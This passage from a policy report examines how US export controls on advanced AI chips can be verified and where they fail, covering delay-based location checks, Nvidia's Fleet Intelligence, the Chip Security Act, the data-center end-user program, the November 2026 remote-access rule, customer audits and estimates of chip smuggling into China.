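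The narrower problem is also difficult next to a restricted country. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a landmark server there would need to receive the chip's reply within about 1.4 ms, excluding processing time, which is realistic only if the server and the chip are in or near the same city. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers near places with a high risk of diversion, and a central registry of where each chip should be.

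With a registry, regulators can compare the delay of each reply with the chip's declared location and its past delays. If replies that used to take 4 ms start taking 12 ms, somebody may have moved the chip. IAPS cautions that a change in the data center's network connections could have the same effect, so a longer delay is a reason to investigate but does not prove the chip moved.

### Stolen keys, false landmarks and silent chips

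The method depends on the private key staying inside the chip. If an owner extracts the key, a computer in Singapore can sign challenges for a chip in Shenzhen, and the replies will arrive as quickly as if the chip were in Singapore. More landmark servers would not help, because they would all measure the distance to the computer that holds the copied key.

Where the manufacturer puts the key matters for the same reason. Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing it in "a trusted platform module (TPM) or similar solution". A TPM is a small security chip, and in many servers it is a separate part on the main circuit board. If the key were there, an owner could leave the board in Singapore and ship the AI chip to China. Fusing the key into the AI chip at manufacture avoids this weakness.

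An adversary could also take over a landmark server and make it report false times, without touching a chip. Using several servers under separate control would make this attack harder, as would checking their results against each other.

The method's largest weakness is that it cannot locate a chip that doesn't reply. Avellar and Grunewald say it could not detect diversion between export and installation, because a chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse has no power or network connection. It also cannot reach a chip that someone has switched off or disconnected. Some data centers stay off the internet for security, and a smuggler can do the same to avoid the check.

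IAPS compares location checks with phone networks' registers of stolen handsets. When someone tries to connect a stolen phone, the network can look up its identification number and refuse service. This works because a phone is not much use without a network. But a cluster of AI chips can train a model without an outside connection if its owner has brought in the data, so smugglers lose little by keeping it offline.

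A chip's failure to reply is still informative if somebody has a list of the chips that should reply, but some chips will stop replying simply because they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, an honest operator with 100,000 chips would remove about 450 a year because of faults. An operator could hide a small number of diverted chips among such failures, but would have trouble explaining why 5,000 stopped replying in the same week.

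### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Engineers have already built a basic version of delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, an initially optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centers. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

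EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence combines telemetry, the data that servers send about their own operation, with measurements of communication delay. Avellar and Grunewald describe the delay check as timing messages between the chips and servers that Nvidia runs. Because Nvidia both controls these landmark servers and sells the chips, it has detailed technical knowledge but also a financial interest in the results.

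On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips and that the company would continue checking customers' sites after shipment.

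100,000 chips is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in the database that Koopmanschap and Barten used. Epoch AI's tally of alleged diversions was almost three times the 100,000 figure, although Epoch counted H100 equivalents and Nvidia counted physical chips. The new requirement should raise coverage. It applies to neoclouds abroad, which are a particular concern because they both hold chips and rent them to customers elsewhere, but not to Nvidia's other overseas customers.

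Operators have commercial reasons to comply. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, says Fleet Intelligence is free and expects the changes to matter most to Nvidia's partners with business in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A neocloud that loses its standing with Nvidia may have trouble getting the next generation of chips.

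Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more cautious about the tool's effect when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

### Whether the tool travels with the chip

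Fleet Intelligence is software that the operator has to deploy. Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia has 10,000 chips and secretly sells 2,000 of them to a buyer in Shenzhen. The chips keep their identity keys, but the buyer can remove the monitoring software by erasing the servers' drives, then install different software and never contact Nvidia. The buyer has no partner status to protect, and the chips work without Fleet Intelligence.

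The only remaining clue is that 2,000 chips have stopped reporting from the old site. Nvidia or BIS can ask the neocloud about them and send someone to look. This is better than having no record, but it relies on watching the original operator, and nothing from the chips shows where they are now.

By the definitions used so far, Fleet Intelligence is partly chip-bound and partly facility-bound. It verifies the chip's identity, but the operator runs the software that collects the evidence and is under commercial pressure to keep it running. After a resale, the check works again only if the new owner installs the software.

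Putting the location check in the chip's firmware would make it more like a control that travels with the chip. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chip makers would issue a firmware update that lets chips answer challenges, and updated chips would keep that ability after a sale. But BIS would ask the exporter or the end user to start each check, so a smuggler could still ignore the request.

An unwilling owner would take part only if the chip lost some function when it failed to check in. IAPS calls this "region locking" and gives the example of printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. A region-locked AI chip might shut down or slow its connections to other chips until it passed a location check. The check would in effect become a condition of the operating license. This would solve much of the problem of chips that don't respond to location checks, but a broken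 cable or a failed landmark server could then disrupt a data center that was following the rules.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, which would apply to all exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Avellar and Grunewald report that the vote was unanimous.

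The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Under the committee's text, as quoted by Rehman, the mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. It must do this only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the requirement covers only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

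A location signal from the chip would be only one way to comply, alongside on-site audits and companies' written assurances. The Congressional Budget Office's official cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), calls these assurances "legal attestations", but they involve no cryptography. Avellar and Grunewald quote stricter wording, under which chips would need "mechanisms that implement location verification". Under the committee's broader list, the department could satisfy the main requirement with facility-bound checks alone.

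The longer list also includes options for data centers that stay off the internet. Trade associations argued that such sites could not comply with the bill. The CAIS Action Fund replies that these sites could use on-site audits, or a certification from a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, that keeps secure control of the chips.

The committee also gave the department more time than the original bill did. Rehman has no legal training but compares the two versions and quotes the relevant passages.

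| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Set up reporting of possible diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

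If the bill became law in December 2026, the first requirement could arrive as late as December 2027, and any stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. By then, the most advanced chips sold in 2026 might no longer matter much for frontier training, given Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how quickly new chips displace old ones. Rehman urges the department to move much faster than these deadlines require.

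Of the bill's provisions, the reporting rule deals most directly with chips that do not respond. Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, a mechanism still failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. They would also have to report evidence of tampering or false location signals. The CAIS Action Fund describes a narrower duty, in which companies keep the location data and notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the wording that Rehman quotes, a company could have to report a chip just because it failed to respond and no one could explain why.

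The March version would also allow, but not require, the department to track where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants tracking to be mandatory. The choice affects how well a delay check would work, because IAPS expects a central registry to make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state groups. Without a registry, BIS would have to rely on companies to notice when a chip was missing.

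The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require 10 more full-time employees at BIS and to cost the agency $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That money would pay for writing rules, processing applications, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. The estimate does not include a government inspection force, so exporters or private auditors would presumably do most of the checking.

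### Kill switches and geofencing

The CAIS Action Fund quotes a provision that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The provision's two examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which keeps a chip from working outside an approved area.

The group says that the bill "explicitly forbids" these features, but the provision it quotes only means that the bill does not require them. Under that wording, a manufacturer could still add them voluntarily, and another law could still require them. The quotation comes from a 2025 text, so its effect depends on whether Congress enacts a version with the same provision.

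If it does, the Chip Security Act will support only controls that report information. The Commerce Department could require a chip to respond to location challenges, but it could not use this law to make the chip slow down or stop when it failed to respond. It also could not use the law to require region locking or an operating license that halts the chip.

In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Foreign buyers who fear a remote shutdown also have reason to object. Location checks carry less security risk, because the code that signs a challenge does not need access to the customer's data or the ability to stop the chip. They still add software that handles messages from outside, and a flaw in that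 software could let an attacker in.

### Whether location checks are feasible

The chip industry has also objected that the technology is not ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. Technology and semiconductor associations argued in a letter that the technology needed years of further review and validation "at a global deployment scale", according to the CAIS Action Fund. Other trade groups warned that tracking requirements could make American chip companies less competitive.

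Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, gives a different account from Nvidia's. Foster, who worked as a particle physicist and has designed computer chips, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology to track chips after their sale was readily available and that Nvidia had already built much of it into its chips. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

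In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement the bill's measures. Newsroom America, which relays the interview, reports that he described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, which is secondhand evidence from a supporter of the bill. But the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence later in November also supports his account.

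Part of the disagreement is about what "feasible" means. The H100 prototype and the deployment of Fleet Intelligence are good evidence that a company can time signals from large numbers of chips in working data centers, so it is hard to argue that the technology is simply untested. The CAIS Action Fund also argues that demanding proof at global scale before allowing a requirement is circular, because the companies demanding this proof also oppose the deployment that would provide it.

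The industry's objection is stronger when owners are trying to cheat. The neoclouds that run Fleet Intelligence want to keep buying from Nvidia, so their cooperation shows little about how the method would perform against a smuggler with a private fiber line or a stolen key. IAPS, which favors adopting the method soon, says that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate it and that landmark server placement needs more work. On this evidence, requiring proof of the exact country of every exported chip would be premature, but requiring proof that connected chips in Singapore are not in China looks achievable with present technology.

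Location checks could instead help competitiveness. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification, the government has to choose between blocking sales to countries with a smuggling risk and accepting that some chips will reach China. A credible location check could make it easier to approve those sales. BIS has used this reasoning before. According to Burga, it made one authorization for pre-approved buyers conditional on their ability to verify that chips had not left the intended country, and named delay-based location verification as a possible method.

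Congress may settle the immediate question through the annual defense authorization act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott for the first time publicly supported adding chip measures to the bill, according to a Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three chip-export bills needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. As of December 4, the chip measures were not law.

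Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a license to operate an advanced AI chip. The license would be checked before the chip could connect. A location check has no penalty for a chip that doesn't respond. The bill would add one by bringing back the operating license, and with it the power to disable the chip.

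## Conditions on the data center, its operator and its customers

The US government already attaches conditions to the export of AI chips that have no special mechanism to enforce them. It allows a shipment to a named company or site, and in return the company promises to guard the chips, keep records, check its customers and report to BIS. The chips work the same whether or not the company keeps its promise, so BIS's main leverage is that it can stop the next shipment.

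This kind of control relies on the operator because the operator can find out who is paying for the computing power, which no chip can report. The operator has access to this information because it signs the contracts, opens the accounts and sends the bills.

### The Data Center Validated End User program

BIS set out a detailed version of this bargain in an October 2024 rule that created Data Center Validated End User (VEU) status (Federal Register, 2024). Once BIS approves an operator, exporters can ship chips to its approved data centers without applying for a license each time. The status is open to operators in any country where the chips need a license, except China and other countries under a US arms embargo. An operator that BIS turns down can still apply for ordinary export licenses.

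The program works as follows:

1. The operator, or an exporter on its behalf, applies to BIS. The application lists the items it wants and its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids naming them. It also discloses any dealings with sanctioned organizations and describes the site's security, its network, its suppliers and how much computing power each intended use needs.
2. The host state gives the US government assurances that the technology will be safe and secure. The operator cannot do this itself, so its government has to deal with the Commerce and State Departments.
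3. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review the application. They look at the operator's record on export controls and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion, and they may decide to visit the site first.
4. BIS sends an approval letter that names the permitted items and sets conditions. For example, the operator may have to admit US inspectors, keep out people who work for barred organizations, and limit the computing power it supplies to countries of concern.
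5. Twice a year, the operator reports its inventory of chips, when each delivery arrived and who received it, how it is using the computing power, and who its customers are. The report for January to June is due on July 15, and the report for the rest of the year on January 15.
6. BIS can change, suspend or revoke the status, for one site or for all of them.

Approval covers a particular company at a particular address. The operator may use the chips only at its own facility in an authorized country. It can move them to another of its approved sites in the same country, but it needs separate permission to send them abroad. It cannot transfer them to another company, even one next door. It must also promptly tell BIS about any important change to the information in its application.

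The semi-annual reports are a slow way to discover a diversion. An operator that secretly sold chips on January 2 would not have to give BIS an inventory covering that date until July 15, and it would write the inventory itself. If chips required a weekly operating license, the operator would have to start lying within days to hide the sale. On-site reviews partly make up for these weaknesses, but they happen only if BIS decides to carry them out.

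Chips already installed also keep running after the status is revoked, because revocation only stops exporters from using the authorization to send the operator new ones. The threat of revocation is therefore serious for a company that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but it weakens once the company has all the chips it wants.

BIS expected the 2024 rule to produce only ten applications. The program suits large operators that can handle the paperwork and have a government willing to vouch for them, so it was unlikely to cover scattered small resellers and cloud companies.

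The current standing of the Data Center VEU program is unclear. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that split the program's status into "universal" and "national" versions. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to exporters, describes the national version as open to data center operators that own their computing capacity and pass a review by several agencies. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, still carried the application instructions for the original Data Center VEU when it checked for updates on June 25, 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the program's reporting duties as current. The original program therefore appears to remain in effect, even though the Diffusion Rule replaced it. But BIS rescinded most of that rule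 only in November, so an operator would be wise to ask which status it can now apply for.

### Terms for a single deal

Individual agreements now include much of what the Diffusion Rule would have required of everyone. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) describes the current administration as applying many of the same security requirements and customer checks country by country or case by case. For example, when the administration announced an authorization for certain Middle Eastern countries, it said that any licenses would be subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

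That phrase could cover almost everything in the VEU program or very little of it. An outsider would need to know which sites the licenses name, how often US officials can visit, and whether the operator may rent the chips to Chinese companies. Terms negotiated for one deal can fit a site's risks better than a general rule, but they are harder for outsiders to judge.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese company to promise to screen remote users. It also limits a product's total shipments to China and Macau to 50 percent of what American customers receive for use in the United States. BIS can check shipment totals against the seller's records, but someone has to look at the Chinese company's records to check whether it screens remote users.

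### The right building and the wrong customer

A chip can pass its location check while a customer in another country uses it remotely. For example, an operator in Johor Bahru with permission to keep its chips in Malaysia could rent all of them over the internet to a company in Beijing that is training a model, and every chip would still pass.

In January 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a foreign customer's remote use of software on American servers was not an "export", provided the customer could not download the software or receive controlled technology.

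As a result, the rules restricted buying chips more than renting them. The license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A subsidiary could not freely buy the chips for its office in Singapore, but it could rent the same model from a nearby data center.

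Large Chinese companies seem to have used this gap heavily. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, finds that Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they accessed remotely. They could also have rented chips in the United States, but Carnegie suggests that they preferred other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

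Critics of location checks therefore have a good point when they say that a chip's location means little without the customer's identity. A rule meant to keep advanced computing power from Chinese AI developers can fail even if the chip passes every location check. Better timing would not help, because the chip is where it should be.

Location still matters, however. An operator can refuse a remote customer, limit what it uses or close its account only while the operator has the chips. Once the chips are in a data center in China, the former operator's customer checks no longer affect who uses them. A rule about users therefore needs both customer checks and location checks, which help keep the chips with the operator.

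### What the November 2026 rule covers

The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is BIS's main attempt to close the gap. An interim final rule applies before the public has commented on it. The comment period for this one runs until January 19, 2027, so its details may still change. BIS calls AI "super intelligence" in the rule, following an executive order on terminology, but the rule covers the familiar AI chips and the servers that contain them.

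The rule's origin is also unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

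The rule partly keeps BIS's old position on cloud services. It regulates the chips that provide the service. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered there. The data center can be anywhere in the world.

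If a data center signs up its first Chinese customer years after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though nobody moves a chip. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, then needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original sale. The legal obligation therefore survives a resale, but the control works only if the new owner knows about it and complies, because the chips will run for any customer.

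The rule does not ban Chinese customers outright, because BIS will review applications case by case. BIS could approve a license on the condition that the operator limits what a customer does or reports on the customer's use. Carnegie notes that BIS already had the authority to restrict foreign cloud services through conditions on chip licenses but had not historically used it, though the 2024 VEU rule listed such a limit as a possible condition. The new rule applies the limit to data centers generally, including those that never sought special status.

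### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By Nvidia's published figures, an H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold is then:

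12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 330 of them reach the threshold. The Shanghai startup INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, which is roughly seven times the threshold if those chips were comparable to B200s. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time, but it would now need a license.

Only computing power that goes to companies from the embargoed countries counts toward the threshold. A data center with 50,000 H100s could rent 500 to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold, while one with 1,000 could exceed it by renting most of its chips to that company.

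TPP measures speed, not how long a customer uses the chips, so a company that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds the limit, while one that rents 750 all year does not. If the second company's chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the year, less than a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the training cap used earlier as an example. The threshold therefore leaves room for smaller models and experiments but makes frontier training difficult at any one site.

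The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers" to keep operators from staying under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites check whether BIS might count those sites together, and consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the threshold and the counting method to be important subjects for public comment.

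A customer could instead rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies. Each operator would see an account below the threshold, and none would normally know about the other nine. The customer would have difficulty training one large model across the ten data centers, but could use the chips for separate experiments or to run copies of a finished model. BIS would need to combine reports from all ten operators to catch this.

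### Who has to know what

The rule gives different duties to the companies along the route from the chip seller to the remote customer.

| Company | What it has to find out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller or server builder | Whether the chips are going to a data center that will supply more than the threshold to companies from embargoed countries | Before exporting or transferring the chips |
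| Reseller, or another company passing chips on | The same, even if the chips are inside a foreign-made server | Before each new transfer |
| Data center owner or operator | Who its customers are, who ultimately owns them, and how much computing power they receive directly or indirectly | Before a change of use takes it over the threshold |

US export rules often ignore small amounts of American content in a foreign product, such as a foreign-made server. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on that allowance here if they know of the forbidden use. A server builder in Taiwan with that knowledge can't avoid the rule by mounting the chips in a machine so expensive that they make up only a small share of its value.

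"Knowledge" is still the weak point, because a seller that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies may not know that the data center plans to serve a Chinese AI company. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership from an embargoed country. This expectation makes it harder for a company that never asked to plead ignorance, but it does not give a small exporter the means to trace ownership through several jurisdictions.

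Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to such customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. An operator that misses the deadline and continues the service will "face future export restrictions", so the penalty again affects future shipments. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may dispute how far they were already in violation.

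The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance runs recommendation systems and also develops advanced AI models, and the same chips can often do both jobs. An operator that relies on the exemption would therefore need to know who the customer is and have some way to tell whether the customer had switched from one job to the other. The customer has an obvious reason to describe the work as recommendations.

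### Five countries and the exclusion for American companies

The rule's second main requirement is a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This requirement applies regardless of who the data center's remote customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

This requirement excludes chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent company there. To use the exclusion, the seller or other company making the shipment must file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips for its data center in Johor without a license for that destination, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one.

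BIS presumably trusts the American company more because US courts and regulators can easily take action against its parent. The exclusion uses the location of the operator's headquarters as a rough substitute for checking the site, which saves work but does not show that the operator has good physical security or honest managers.

BIS describes the exclusion as applying to the five-country requirement, which is separate from the remote-access requirement, so the exclusion also does not determine who may use the chips. If the American company in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer, it faces the same license question as its Malaysian competitor. A Malaysian company needs a license to receive the chips even if it has no Chinese customers.

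### Checking customers and accounting for chip-hours

Customer checks, often called "know your customer" or KYC checks, came from banking. An operator verifies a customer's identity, finds out who owns it, and compares the names with lists of barred organizations. Under the November rule, the operator also has to find out where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. If the customer resells computing power, the operator has to ask who the end users are, because the rule covers indirect access.

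*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the US government should require cloud companies to make such checks and report the results to federal authorities. It says the Trump and Biden administrations have both proposed such a regime. Reporting would help with the customer who rents from ten companies, since the authorities could see all ten accounts.

A customer check covers only the customers that an operator declares, so a dishonest operator could check five companies and leave a sixth off the list. In an audit of provisioned compute, auditors look for that sixth customer by comparing the computing power assigned to declared customers with what the operator's chips could have supplied.

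Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s. In a 30-day month, they can provide 7.2 million chip-hours:

10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 7,200,000 chip-hours

The operator's records show that declared customers used 5.9 million chip-hours and that the chips were idle or under repair for another 600,000. The remaining 700,000 chip-hours equal 972 chips working all month. If they went to an undeclared Chinese company, its computing power would be about 15 million TPP, which is over the threshold. The auditor doesn't yet know where those chip-hours went, but can ask the operator to account for them.

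The auditor needs records that the operator could not easily alter consistently. Ansari observes that cloud companies already log chip-hours, power and network traffic, which the auditor could compare. If the operator claims 972 chips were idle but the building's power use suggests they were busy, one of the records is wrong. The auditor also needs an independent count of the chips, or the operator could hide a customer by leaving that customer's chips out of the inventory.

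This kind of audit is poor at catching a customer who lies to an honest operator. If a Chinese company rents chips through a front company in Singapore, the operator bills every chip-hour to a declared account and the totals match. Somebody then has to notice that the account is suspicious, for example because a firm with four employees and no products is spending millions of dollars a month. Payment records and ownership registers may show who controls the firm. Login locations are weaker evidence, because a customer can route its connection through another country.

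Customer checks answer part of the objection to location checks by connecting an account to a company, and the audit answers another part by testing whether the declared accounts explain all the work. Together with a location check, they can provide good evidence about a cooperative operator, but much less about an operator and a customer who have agreed to cheat and can forge documents for each other.

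The checks create problems even when everybody is honest. An operator has to collect sensitive information about its customers and may have to give it to a foreign government. The VEU application does not require customer lists where the law forbids them, which leaves BIS with incomplete information. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that restricting remote access means managing the use of computing power over time, whereas the older controls blocked individual shipments. Unlike a shipment, which needs one decision, a customer needs repeated review because its owner, its work or its number of chips can change every month.

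The November rule concerns overseas data centers, so it does little about a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would clarify that US export controls can cover some foreign use of computers in the United States. The Institute expects the act to require similar customer checks.

### Where the conditions lapse

The most direct way to escape these conditions is to move the chips. If an operator in Malaysia sends 2,000 chips to Shenzhen, the security plan still describes the Malaysian building, and the customer list still covers the accounts there. The law forbids the shipment, but no condition on the old site stops the chips from working at the new one. On-site inspectors can discover that chips are missing if they have a reliable list of the chips and see the actual machines, and monitoring software such as Fleet Intelligence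 may show that the chips have stopped reporting.

A sale of the operator is less obvious because the chips may not leave their racks. If another company buys the machines, it does not inherit the seller's VEU status, and the transfer would need its own authorization. If an investor buys the operator's shares, the same company keeps running the building under a new parent. The VEU rules require the company to report that change, which gives BIS a chance to review or revoke its status. In the five countries on the new list, an American operator could also lose its exclusion from the license requirement if a foreign company became its ultimate parent. BIS can enforce these rules only if someone reports or notices the sale. Until then, the new owner may control who uses the chips while BIS's records still describe the old one.

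An operator can also lie from the beginning. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. These are suspicions, but they show how large the risk could be. A dishonest operator can exploit a control that relies on its records, because it both holds the chips and reports on them.

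The host state can break the arrangement by refusing to let US officials in. BIS has no right to enter a building in another country without that country's consent, which is one reason it asks for assurances under the VEU program before any chips arrive. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. It could respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status for the country in US export controls, and it could bar the companies involved from receiving American goods. A government that wants more American chips has good reason to avoid these penalties, but they might not persuade a government that has decided to keep the chips it already has. If the host state took over the site, BIS would have no cooperative party there.

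Finally, a condition can end because the US government changes its rules. Under the 2024 rule in the Federal Register, an operator is no longer bound by the VEU conditions on a chip once that chip stops needing a license for the data center's location. The operator must still let inspectors see the old records, and it remains liable for earlier violations. But if BIS relaxed the controls on H100s for Malaysia to allow more sales, it could also release operators there from the conditions on H100s they already had.

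## Which checks catch diverted chips

Chip smuggling to China provides the best evidence for comparing chip-bound and facility-bound controls, because prosecutors and journalists have described the schemes in some detail. In the two largest alleged cases, people inspected the machines in person, so these cases provide evidence about inspections as well as paperwork.

### The scale of smuggling

In October 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of ways to locate exported chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, and cites an unattributed estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

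Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Isabel Juniewicz, gives a central estimate of 466,000 chips diverted over two years, with a 90 percent probability that the true number is between 211,000 and 1,086,000. In H100 equivalents, which give faster chips more weight, the central estimate is about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 378,000 chips for the same two years.

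Juniewicz estimated the total by two methods, both using simulations that repeatedly draw random values for each uncertain number. The first method starts with publicly alleged diversions, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales up the result to include diversions that nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of gray-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors. The medians are about 530,000 H100 equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second, and the published figure blends the two.

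The rough agreement is reassuring, but the first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Juniewicz uses a central value of 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so each chip in a known case represents about four. At 80 percent, it would represent only 1.25. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in her list of alleged diversions, and her model allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of thousands but not a more precise estimate.

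### Three routes into China

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS report, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three ways that restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

| Route | What Kondi found | Where a check might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese universities and research institutions buy chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without credentials | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million, from July 2025 to January 2026 | At the last approved owner, because the chips are already in China |
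| Traders send chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, from 2023 to 2025 | In customs records, or when chips never appear at the declared data center |
| A company with obscure owners imports chips into Southeast Asia | Megaspeed, with $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 | In ownership records, or in a count of the company's chips |

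The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, not of smuggled chips. The first two routes total about $15 million, but Kondi counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and says the findings almost certainly understate the problem.

Trade statistics suggest a larger flow of diverted chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but so could differences in how the two customs services record goods that pass through a third port. The gap is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify any particular chip.

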